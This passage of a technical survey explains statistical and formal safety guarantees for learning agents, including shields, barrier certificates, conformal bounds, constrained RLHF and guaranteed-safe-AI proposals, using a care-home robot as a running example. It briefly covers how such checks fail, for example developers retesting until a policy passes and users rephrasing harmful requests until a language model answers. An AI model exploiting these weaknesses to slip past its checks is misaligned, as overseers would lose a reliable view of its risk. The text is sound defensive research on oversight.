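A small change to a policy should change its risk only slightly, so it seems wasteful to discard the old test altogether. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove a bound for this case. Suppose that the tested policy has a violation bound of p, and that the new policy never makes any action more than c times as likely as before. The environment responds to each action as it did before, so over H steps, no run can become more than c^H times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the runs that contain a violation gives

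Pr(violation under the new policy) ≤ p × c^H.

This requires no new test, but the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose the home has tested a robot that goes direct on 5% of its attempts and has up to ten attempts per delivery. Its certified bound is 0.005. With c = 1.1, a new policy may go direct on 5.5% of attempts. The true risk then rises from about 0.0047 to 0.0049, but the bound rises to 0.013. If the tested robot never went direct, the new one can't either, whatever the value of c.

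In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the original policy, with a horizon of 21 steps, gave a bound of 0.009. At c = 1.12, the formula gave a bound of 0.1 for the new policy, and the robot reached the goal about 2% sooner. At c = 1.25, the bound was 1, which guarantees nothing. When Cloete and colleagues tested the new policies directly, 1,000 runs gave bounds of about 0.025 across this range. For policies trained under the constraint, the bounds stayed at that level even at c = 100. For any substantial change, a new test therefore gives a much better bound than the formula, if the designer can run it safely.

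Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, reweight the old log to estimate a new policy's risk. If the new policy goes direct twice as often as the old one, each direct trip in the log counts double. Estimating the risk of many candidate policies this way and picking the boldest that seems to meet the limit would favour candidates whose risk is underestimated by chance. To avoid this, the method starts near the safe policy, raises the cap on the ratio c step by step, and stops before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one unseen worst case, exceeds the limit.

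The guarantee is an average over the logs that the home might have collected, and it has no separate δ. An average risk of 1% could mean a 10% risk after one log in ten and no risk after the others. To be 95% confident that the risk is at most 1%, the home would have to set the average limit at 0.05%, because the risk can then exceed 1% after at most one log in 20. The guarantee also has an extra term for how much one run could change the cap. The exact weights are too slow to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

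These experiments permitted much more risk than a moral constraint would. In a task modelled on molecule design, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals broke the constraint. Moderate control, with the limit on violations still above 60%, improved the final result because the agent wasted fewer trials on impossible molecules.

### Certificates that use a learned model

Conformal safety analysis adds a model of the dynamics to the test. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict where the system will go. They compare its predictions with 1,000 runs to find a margin of error that contains the true path in 90% of runs. From each of 2,000 new starting states, they then draw this margin around the predicted path and check whether any part of it touches a forbidden state. If a fraction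 v of the N starting states pass, the probability of a safe run is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where α is the 10% chance that the true path leaves the margin.

With these settings and δ = 0.05, the formula can't exceed 0.83 even if every starting state passes, so it can never rule out a 17% risk of violation. Simply counting violations in the 1,000 runs used to set the margin would bound the risk at 0.3% if none occurred. The theorem also assumes that the 90% figure holds from every starting state, but conformal methods normally establish it only on average. The predictions could be accurate in most of the building but wrong whenever the robot starts beside a bedroom.

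In exchange, the method shows which starting states look dangerous, can check longer horizons with the same model, and provides a signal for training safer policies. Ma and colleagues tested it in seven simulated settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying drones. On the pole task, it gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods did beyond 20. Two of those methods got long guarantees with the drones, but only because they had learned to hover almost in place.

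In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use test runs to decide what the agent should practise next. From 1,000 runs, they build a strict and a lenient barrier certificate, which are functions that mark off a region of states as safe. States that only the lenient certificate marks as safe are doubtful. A neural network generates more of these states, and the agent continues training from starting points that lead to them. Because retraining changes the policy, they must then compute new bounds.

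| Lower and upper bounds on the violation probability | Ant (a walking robot) | CartPole (balancing a pole) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| After ordinary further training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| After training on doubtful states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

The targeted training clearly helped, but upper bounds of 15% and 18% would be far too high for a care home. The bounds also assume that deployment runs resemble the sampled ones. The shortcut formula behind these figures is unsafe for rare violations. When a certificate has one adjustable parameter and no violations are observed, the formula gives a bound of zero after any number of runs, while the theorem Prashant and Easwaran derive it from gives the zero-failure bound.

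### Testing language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The language model then learns to maximise the reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost, and the algorithm returns it only if it passes a test on held-out prompts. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the expected cost of an answer is at most a threshold τ.

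In 30 full runs on a small model with δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. By the zero-failure bound, this implies with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 9.5% of the time, which just about supports the claimed limit of 10%. In a second experiment, with one trial at each of five thresholds, the method met all five, while an earlier method called Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated the new method's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

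Like other limits on expected cost, this one lets harmless answers offset harmful ones, and here the scores can also be negative. If 99 answers score −10 and one scores +500, the average is −4.9, below a threshold of zero. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, between 1% and 3% of the new models' answers were harmful even according to the cost model.

The threshold of zero is also arbitrary. The cost model learns only which of two answers is more harmful, and its predictions depend on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would change none of these predictions, but it could make a passing policy fail the test. Safe RLHF included extra training terms that pushed harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these out, so someone would have to compare the scores with human judgements to find out how harmful an answer with a score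 of zero is.

Even a cost model with a meaningful zero misclassifies some answers. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), an expert checked 94 answers that the Safe RLHF cost model had marked as safe and found eight unsafe. Testing on more prompts would make the estimated average score more precise, but it would not correct these errors.

Prinster and colleagues bound the expected share of false claims in answers to medical questions, a measure closer to real harm. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, another model split them into separate claims, and annotators or software checked these against reference answers. The method removes claims below a confidence threshold, chosen so that the false share of the remaining claims stays within a set limit on average. It met every limit tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. However, the measure ignores how serious each error is, so a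 wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose.

A developer could instead have people label a random sample of answers as harmful or harmless and apply the zero-failure bound directly. If all 2,995 answers in the sample are correctly labeled harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that at most one answer in 1,000 is harmful. A service that gives a million answers a day could still give 1,000 harmful ones.

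### How a passed test can mislead

The bound requires independent runs. Suppose the company tests 30 deliveries in each of ten homes, and whether the robot intrudes depends entirely on the type of door a home has. The company then has ten independent results instead of 300, and a clean record supports a bound of 26%, not 1%. A clean record can't reveal this dependence, because dependence shows up as intrusions that cluster in a few homes, on a few nights or after one software update. The company therefore has to prevent the problem by sampling many homes.

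Testing until something passes is another way to get a false certificate. A robot whose risk is just over 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 clean deliveries. If the company retrains and retests it 20 times without making it safer, the chance that some version passes is 64%. Waiting for a clean streak is worse, because such a robot will eventually produce 299 clean deliveries in a row, after about 1,900 deliveries on average. Signs of this problem are failed tests before the pass, or a certified policy that does worse on fresh data. If the company plans for 20 tests in advance, it can divide δ among them, which raises the requirement for each test from 299 clean deliveries to 597. Each version also needs new test data, because a developer who has seen why the last version failed can fit the next one to the same cases.

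Rare and serious cases may never come up in the test. Suppose that in one delivery in 10,000, a resident has fallen behind the door, and the robot always pushes it open. A test of 2,995 deliveries has a 74% chance of containing no such case. The bound of 0.001 would still be true, but the company would learn of the fault only from a real incident. To test for it, the company can stage the situation. If 299 staged runs are clean, the robot mishandles at most 1% of such cases, at 95% confidence, so they add at most one injury per million deliveries to the total. Random testing would need three million clean runs to establish the same limit. But someone has to think of the case before it can be staged, and know roughly how often it occurs.

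People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Residents who get used to the robot may start leaving their doors open, and staff may stop watching it. The violation rate then gradually rises after installation even though the policy hasn't changed. If no kind of run becomes more than twice as common as in the test, the violation bound at most doubles, by the same reasoning as in *SPoRt*. But no such limit applies to situations that never arose in the test.

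Some users of language models look for failures. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and note that users may rephrase a harmful request to avoid detection. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 variations of a request. Someone who tries 1,000 variations at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and someone who learns from each refusal will probably need far fewer tries.

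## Extending guarantees to large environments and neural networks

A shield's safety guarantee holds for a neural network of any size, because the proof covers every policy that takes only permitted actions. Large environments are harder, because someone has to work out the permitted actions from a model of the environment. For a real building, that model quickly becomes too large to compute with, and estimating it takes more data than anyone can collect.

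### Why the numbers grow so fast

A model needs a separate state for every combination of facts that may matter. Suppose the care home has 50 residents, and the robot needs to know whether each one is in their room and whether they have agreed to a visit. Each resident then has four possible combinations, so the whole home has 4^50, or about 10^30, states before counting the robot's own position. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. A model with only 17 yes-or-no facts has 131,072 states, roughly as many as the Pac-Man game that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues shielded.

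When the dynamics are learned, every action in every state also needs its own data, because without further assumptions, what happens in one state reveals nothing about another. Take 100,000 states and five actions, and suppose that each of the 500,000 pairs has one rare outcome whose probability the home wants to bound at 0.001. For all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each may be false with probability at most 0.05/500,000, or one in ten million. The zero-failure formula then gives

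N = ln(10,000,000) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 16,100

clean samples per pair, or about eight billion in all. The main cause is the number of pairs, because the joint confidence adds only a logarithmic factor. At one action per second, a robot would need 255 years. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would need a little over two hours, but the bounds would then describe the simulator. With 20 more yes-or-no facts, even the simulator would need about 500 years.

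These bounds apply to single steps, and the remaining risk adds up over an episode. A risk of 0.001 at each of 100 steps can come to 9.5%. Keeping the total within 1% in the home requires a bound of about 0.0001 per step, which takes ten times as much data, or 80 billion samples.

All of this assumes that the robot can tell which state it is in. Suppose it sees only a closed door, and a resident is behind that door 10% of the time at noon and 90% at night. Even a long log from noon, which gives an accurate estimate for noon, gives the wrong estimate for night. The robot could treat its whole history of observations as its state, but with ten possible observations per step, there are ten billion histories after ten steps. The usual model for such cases is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in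 *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, note that bounding the number of samples for this model is difficult without additional assumptions.

### Leaving out what doesn't matter

The simplest remedy is a safety abstraction. If the robot visits one resident at a time, the shield may need to track only the robot's position and that resident's situation. With 200 positions and four possible situations, there are 800 states, and the same joint bound takes about 45 million samples instead of eight billion.

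The designer has to know which facts are safe to leave out, because a mistake won't be visible in the smaller model. Suppose the designer leaves out the battery, but the brakes respond late when it is low. The direct route then leads to an intrusion 1% of the time with a full battery and 5% with a low one. A log with equal numbers of direct trips at each charge level gives an estimate of 3%. The policy can still observe the battery, and it may learn to take the direct route mainly when the charge is low, because reaching the dock is more urgent then. Its true risk on that route is then close to 5%, and a shield that assumes 3% permits the route too often.

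A designer who suspects that the battery matters can keep the small model and give the shield the whole range from 1% to 5%, as in a robust MDP. But this doesn't help with relevant facts that nobody thought of. The facts relevant to a moral rule can also be hard to list, since a resident's consent today may depend on what they told a nurse last week.

### Assuming that similar states behave alike

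A robot cannot count outcomes separately for every position and speed, because there are infinitely many. Control engineers instead assume that the dynamics are smooth. For example, suppose the robot's stopping distance grows by at most half a metre for each extra metre per second of speed. If it stops within 20 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second, it will stop within 25 centimetres at 0.6. A function with a limit like this on its rate of change is called Lipschitz continuous.

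Smoothness makes the number of tests finite, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten test values may be enough for one variable, but ten values for each of six variables make a million combinations.

A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to use smoothness. For each state and action z, it gives a prediction μ(z) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(z), which is small near past observations and large far from them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the true dynamics f differ from an initial guess by a function whose roughness, in a precise mathematical sense, is at most a known number B. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

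|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β × σ(z)

for each state variable, at every z and after every episode, where β depends on B, δ and the amount of data. A single trip therefore tells the robot something about all similar trips. But B has to come from outside the data, like the minimum transition probability in the earlier methods.

The algorithm draws many complete versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process. The agent may use only policies whose expected cost stays within a tightened limit in every version. With enough versions, at least one is very probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics, and the tightening allows for that distance. Each policy must also visit enough uncertain states to be informative. Once no safe policy can do this, the agent stops exploring, and its best policy is provably close to the best it could have reached safely.

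The proof requires an enormous number of versions once there are many variables. For n state variables, the sufficient number is

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where φ is positive and grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ were zero, B = 2 and δ = 0.05 would require about 8,900 versions for four variables and 4 × 10^39 for 45.

The tightening also grows with the square of the horizon H. It equals ζ × √n × H² × C/σ_w, where C is the largest cost per step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the random noise in the robot's movement. For a robot described only by its position on the floor (n = 2), with noise of one centimetre, H = 100 steps and C = 1, the tightening stays below a limit of 0.01 only if one of the sampled versions matches the true dynamics to within seven nanometres.

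Far fewer samples were enough in practice. In simulated tasks of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent kept within the cost limit throughout training and earned nearly the best possible reward. A version that relied only on the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. Another test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around an obstacle while choosing an action 60 times per second from observations of 45 numbers. For this test, a group of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and learning started from recorded trips. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. The safety theorem doesn't cover the neural networks, so the evidence for the car's safety comes from those three runs.

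This method also needs someone to return the agent to its starting point after each episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. The agent begins in a region known to be safe, such as the middle of the corridor. Every plan must lead back to a safe region under all the dynamics that are still plausible, and must pass through a state where the model is uncertain under at least one of them. The agent gets a useful measurement if it reaches that state. If it ends up somewhere else, the model was wrong along the way, and the agent learns from the difference. It can replan before it gets back, as long as a safe way back remains.

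Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the agent never violates its constraints and learns the dynamics accurately enough after a finite number of updates. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost, but it requires smooth dynamics and noise with a known maximum size. They report that agents in car racing and drone navigation tests quickly approached the best policy without compromising safety.

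Both methods find only the policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. If a robot starts by passing a table on the left, it may never discover that passing on the right is quicker, because the routes in between go through the table.

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for wheels and brakes but much less so for people, since a resident who says "go away" instead of "come in" abruptly changes what the robot may do and what will happen next. In the care home, these methods could help guarantee that the robot stops before the threshold, but they can't replace a reliable way to recognise consent.

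### Barrier certificates

Another way to cover infinitely many states is to find a barrier certificate, a single function that proves them all safe. Suppose a robot approaching a bedroom door covers 40% of the remaining distance with each step and may slip by up to another 10% of that distance. At least half the distance remains after every step, so the robot never crosses the threshold. The barrier certificate in this example is the distance to the door.

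In general, a barrier certificate is a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ × h(current state)

for every state in the safe region and every possible disturbance, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h is positive now, it stays positive after each step, and the system never leaves the safe region. But if the floor could also make the robot slip by a fixed centimetre, the inequality would fail close to the door, and the robot might eventually cross.

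To find a certificate, a designer usually chooses a type of function, such as polynomials up to some degree, and has a computer search for the coefficients. If the search fails, a certificate of another form may still exist. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) searched for a certificate that covers all disturbances in a system with two variables. They found none with polynomials of degree 4 or 6, but with degree 8 they found one that covered 45% of the safe region.

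They also show how to use data when the designer knows the dynamics but not how probable each disturbance is. The search then has to satisfy the inequality only for randomly sampled disturbances. The scenario approach gives the number of samples by the same formula as before, with p as the limit for a single step and the coefficients as the adjustable quantities. With confidence 1 − δ, a system that starts where h is positive stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − p)^k. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require about 4,400 samples. This is far fewer than eight billion because the designer already knows how the system responds to each disturbance.

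In the two-variable example, this enlarged the certified region to 65% of the safe region and gave a 95% guarantee for five steps. Over 100 steps, the guarantee falls to 37% under the same formula. A smaller p raises the guarantee but slows the search, because it requires more samples and each sample adds a constraint. The computation took 3.5 seconds with p = 0.5 and almost eight minutes with p = 0.01.

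Wu and colleagues tested ten systems with two to six variables. For three of them, with two, three and four variables, they found no certificate for more than one step. The two-variable system was a model of a jet engine, and the search failed even with p = 0.99. For these three systems, they used another kind of certificate that constrains only the average value of h, but its guarantee covers a single step. The six-variable system had a certificate that covered 97% of the safe region, but its limit was 10% per step, so the guarantee falls to 35% after ten steps.

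*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) presents a method that keeps the guarantee from shrinking indefinitely. The method looks for a robust invariant set, a part of the safe region that the system can't leave under any possible disturbance. In the care home, this might be a dock where the robot's wheels lock. The method then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching this set safely within K steps. The robot stays safe once it gets there, so the guarantee for unlimited time is (1 − p)^K.

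They prove that if every disturbance in the known range can occur and the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point. A robot that has no place in the building where an intrusion is impossible will therefore eventually intrude. A robot also takes the risk of the journey again each time it leaves its dock for another delivery.

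This guarantee for "never" is compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which applies to learners that don't know which transitions are possible. Here, the designer knows the dynamics and the full range of disturbances in advance, and the proof that the robot can't leave the set relies on that knowledge rather than on the data.

In a two-variable example with p = 0.03, Wu and colleagues guarantee that a system starting from a particular state stays safe forever with probability at least 94%, because it reaches the invariant set within two steps. The earlier method's guarantee for the same state falls to 5% after 100 steps. They tested nine systems with up to six variables. In the six-variable system, the invariant set made up 6.5% of the safe region. Their method extended the guarantee to 19% of the safe region if a safety probability of 80% is enough, and to 73% if 50% is enough.

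A moral limit of 1% would be harder to meet. If the robot needs ten steps to reach the invariant set, p has to be about 0.001. A polynomial with 15 coefficients then requires roughly 46,000 samples, 30 times as many as with p = 0.03, and the search has to satisfy a constraint for each sample.

Six variables are also few for a robot. An arm with six joints has twelve, since each joint has an angle and a speed. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288.

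### Shielding with a learned world model

For robots that see through a camera, researchers have tried to learn the model itself with a neural network, called a world model. Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, which compresses each image into a short internal description and learns to predict how that description will change. Before each action, their shield uses the world model to simulate many possible futures and counts how many contain a violation. If too many do, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action instead.

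Two theorems determine how many futures the shield has to imagine. Suppose it looks n steps ahead and wants to know the probability of a violation to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If it could sample from the real environment, it would need

m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

runs. With a learned model, it needs four times as many,

m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ),

and the model has to be accurate enough in every state. The theorem measures accuracy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In every state, the divergence between the true distribution of the next state and the predicted one must be at most ε²/(2n²).

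The condition follows from how errors add up. If the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most α, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(α/2). With α = ε²/(2n²), the difference is at most ε/(2n) per step and ε/2 over n steps. This leaves the other half of ε for sampling error, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs.

For ε = δ = 0.01 and n = 30, the shield needs about 106,000 imagined runs, or 3.2 million imagined steps, before each real action. This is a lot of computation, but a designer can count the runs. The KL divergence must also be below 0.00000006 in every state. On the direct route in the care home, this means a model would have to estimate the 3% risk of intrusion to within about 0.006 percentage points. Estimating that one probability so precisely would take about 35 million trips. With camera images, nobody can list all the states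 to check the model in each one.

The confidence level also applies to each check separately. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the shield makes 1,000 checks, so with δ = 0.01 about ten of them could be wrong. Dividing δ among the checks raises the number of runs needed for each check to about 244,000.

A further theorem deals with hidden states. The world model keeps a summary of everything the robot has seen so far. If this summary keeps all the information about the true state, the error in predicting the true state is at most as large as the error in predicting the summary. DreamerV3's training reduces the error in predicting the summary, which helps, but it doesn't prove that the error is small enough. The summary might also have lost something important, such as a resident's refusal ten minutes earlier.

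Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Using the shield alone made the reward very erratic, apparently because the policy kept steering the robot toward danger and the shield kept stopping it. They therefore also penalized the policy for predicted violations, which agrees with the earlier findings that shields work better when the agent learns from the constraint. The comparison program also used DreamerV3 and an adjustable penalty, but no shield. The table shows averages over five runs, with the simplest of their three penalties.

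| Task | Training steps | Violations with the shield | Violations without it | Final reward with the shield | Final reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, hazards | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Simple robot, hazards and vases | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car, hazards | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield prevented between 43% and 63% of the violations, but it also reduced the reward. Even in the first task, it allowed about nine violations per 1,000-step episode. The rate fell with longer training. Over ten million steps, a version with a more elaborate penalty had 17,049 violations, or fewer than two per episode, compared with 46,153 without the shield. Its final reward was almost the same as that of the comparison program.

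These results don't test the theorem, because the experiments didn't meet its conditions. The shield was meant to permit a risk of up to 10% over the next 30 steps, with ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. The theorem for learned models requires 1,308 imagined runs at these settings, but the shield used 512. Each run also covered only 15 steps, and the shield relied on another learned estimate for the rest. The world model was nearly untrained at first, so its errors were certainly too large then, and nobody measured whether they ever became small enough. Like the step-by-step shields described earlier, a shield that permits a 10% risk at every check can allow a much higher total risk over an episode.

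Later work has moved in two directions. The race-car version of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* still learns its model with neural networks, but it uses several and requires a policy to be safe according to each one. This helps only when the networks make different mistakes. In 2025, Goodall and Belardinelli, working with Hamel-De le Court, instead went back to explicit lists of states and known probabilities. This let them compute a bound for Pac-Man and smaller games, but they gave up learning from images.

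### Language models as agents

The environment of a language-model agent is even harder to model. The state includes at least the text the agent has read and written so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^500 possible texts of only 100 tokens. Assuming smoothness doesn't help much, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

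Testing still works, since it doesn't depend on the number of states. But the guarantees that Chittepu, Prinster and their colleagues obtained for language models cover single answers, and an agent takes many actions in a row, each with its own risk. The developer should therefore apply the zero-failure test to whole tasks.

A safety abstraction can give a much stronger guarantee if the rule depends on only a few facts. Suppose the care home uses a language model agent to answer its email, and the agent can look up residents' medical records. The rule is that no information from these records may leave the home. A shield for this rule needs to remember only whether the agent has opened a record since it last started with an empty memory. If it has, the shield blocks every message to an outside address. This abstraction has two states, however large the language model is, and needs no probabilities.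 The agent can't break the rule if it can read records and send messages only through software that the shield controls.

If the agent had just looked up a resident's medication, the shield would also stop it from telling the resident's daughter when visiting hours begin. To permit such messages, the home would need a classifier that recognises medical information, and the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's error rate. A rule such as "do not mislead the residents" gives the shield no simple fact to track, so the home would need a classifier from the start.

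## Checking whether the assumptions hold in the world

A 1% bound on intrusions applies to a model or a test. It protects real residents only if that model or test resembles their home closely enough, which no proof can establish. The people running the home have to check the resemblance by observation, before the robot starts work and for as long as it stays in service.

### Six checks

The order of the checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. For example, no one can tell whether intrusions in a home are becoming more common if its sensors miss most of them.

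1. The constraint may omit something that matters. Staff can explain the formal rule to residents and ask what a robot could do within it that they would still mind. The warning sign is a complaint about a delivery that the log counts as clean, perhaps because the robot stayed in the corridor but filmed through an open door.
2. The horizon may be shorter than the harm. Someone should ask what can still go wrong after an episode ends. The warning sign is harm that comes to light later, as when the robot leaves a door ajar and a visitor walks in on the resident an hour afterwards.
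3. The sensors may mislabel what happens. Carers can watch a random sample of deliveries and label them without seeing the log. The warning sign is any intrusion that they see and the log lacks.
4. The model may leave out relevant states. Staff can split the log by facts that the model ignores, such as the time of day or which carer is on duty. The warning sign is an intrusion rate that differs between the groups by more than chance would explain.
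5. The dynamics may drift. The home can compare each week's data with the data behind the bound. Intrusions are too rare to show a change quickly, so it should also track common events that affect them. The warning sign is a shift in those events.
6. People may change their behaviour to suit themselves. The home can ask who would save time by working around the robot. The warning sign is a change after installation that makes deliveries suspiciously easy.

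The last check is whether conditions stay the same after testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million test miles safely. If other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, the test record no longer predicts the failure rate. The paper also advises developers of powerful AI to assume that conditions will shift, because using such systems creates new situations.

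### How a valid 1% bound can hide a much higher rate

Suppose the home has a bound of 1% on intrusions and the proof is correct. The log records an intrusion only when a motion sensor detects somebody in the bedroom, but nine out of ten residents the robot disturbs are lying still. The bound then covers only a tenth of all intrusions, so the true rate can be as high as 10%. Logging more deliveries won't reveal the problem, because the sensor will keep missing residents who lie still. But at a true rate of 10%, a carer who watches 30 random deliveries has a 96% chance of seeing at least one intrusion.

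Drift can do similar damage even if the sensors are perfect. Suppose that during the test, the resident was in the bedroom on 20% of deliveries, and the robot intruded on 4% of those. The overall intrusion rate was 0.8%, so the 1% bound held. In winter, a stomach bug keeps residents in their rooms on 95% of deliveries, and the overall rate rises to 3.8%. Over 20 deliveries, the expected number of intrusions is still below one, but about 19 of the rooms will have been occupied, compared with about four in 20 test deliveries. Anyone who tracks occupancy will notice the change within a day or so.

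The third failure comes from the staff. The robot asks for consent through a tablet, and 20% of residents refuse. When a resident refuses, a nurse has to deliver the medicine, so busy nurses start entering "yes" in advance for half of the deliveries. The robot now enters rooms without real consent on at least 10% of deliveries. None of these appear in the log as intrusions, because each has a recorded consent. The logged refusal rate falls from 20% to 10%, which the home might easily mistake for growing trust in the robot.

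Dalrymple and colleagues offer a rough way to account for remaining doubt about a model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, it is right throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90.5%. If a proof that assumes the model is right limits the probability of a violation to 1%, adding the 9.5% chance that the model is wrong raises the limit to about 10.5%. Someone still has to justify the value of ε.

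### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide similar guarantees for AI systems that could cause catastrophes. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. A weaker option is to estimate that limit, as long as the estimate becomes correct with enough computation.

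Their case for this approach is that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal covers a wide range of methods, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

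| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-generated causal models that people can test | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that experts fully audit | Handwritten rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts |
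| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts that people audit |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | A complete account of what people want |

The care-home robot's world model would reach level 3 if experts audited its whole table of probabilities. The robot's rule would be at level 4 if a neural network recognised consent.

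People are usually the hardest part of an open setting to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing each person's possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the system to be safe whichever one occurs. This extends the worst-case reasoning of a robust MDP from transition probabilities to human conduct.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs accurate predictions only along the path the AI chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover every path it might take. People may also be unable to audit the AI's model. Their second reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least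 makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address the case where nobody knows which world model is right. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. A majority vote on whether an action is harmful could go wrong because the member with the true theory may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger. But someone can always invent a theory on which an action is disastrous, so the committee needs a rule for excluding members with implausible theories.

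The rule uses Bayesian probabilities. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and its probability after the data, called the posterior, is proportional to

prior probability × probability of the data under the theory.

Rank the theories by posterior. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The theorem is that, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

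true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept,

for every action and at every time. The data need not be independent, so the agent's own behaviour may affect what it observes.

The proof depends on how far the posterior of the true theory can fall. Misleading data can lower it, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never drops that far, it stays above α, and the true theory always passes the test because the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1.

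In the care home, three theories about the direct route start out equally likely, with intrusion risks of 0.1%, 3% and 20%. After 20 trips without an intrusion, their posterior probabilities are about 63.8%, 35.4% and 0.8%. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167, and a value of 0.016 excludes only the third theory. The cautious estimate is therefore 3%, which is the true risk. Averaging over all three theories would give 1.3%, less than half the true risk.

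The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior, which is a strong requirement for anything as complicated as a care home. The designer also needs to know a lower limit on that prior to choose α. The calculation requires a definition of harm and exact posteriors, which are rarely feasible to compute. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version that uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. It holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount.

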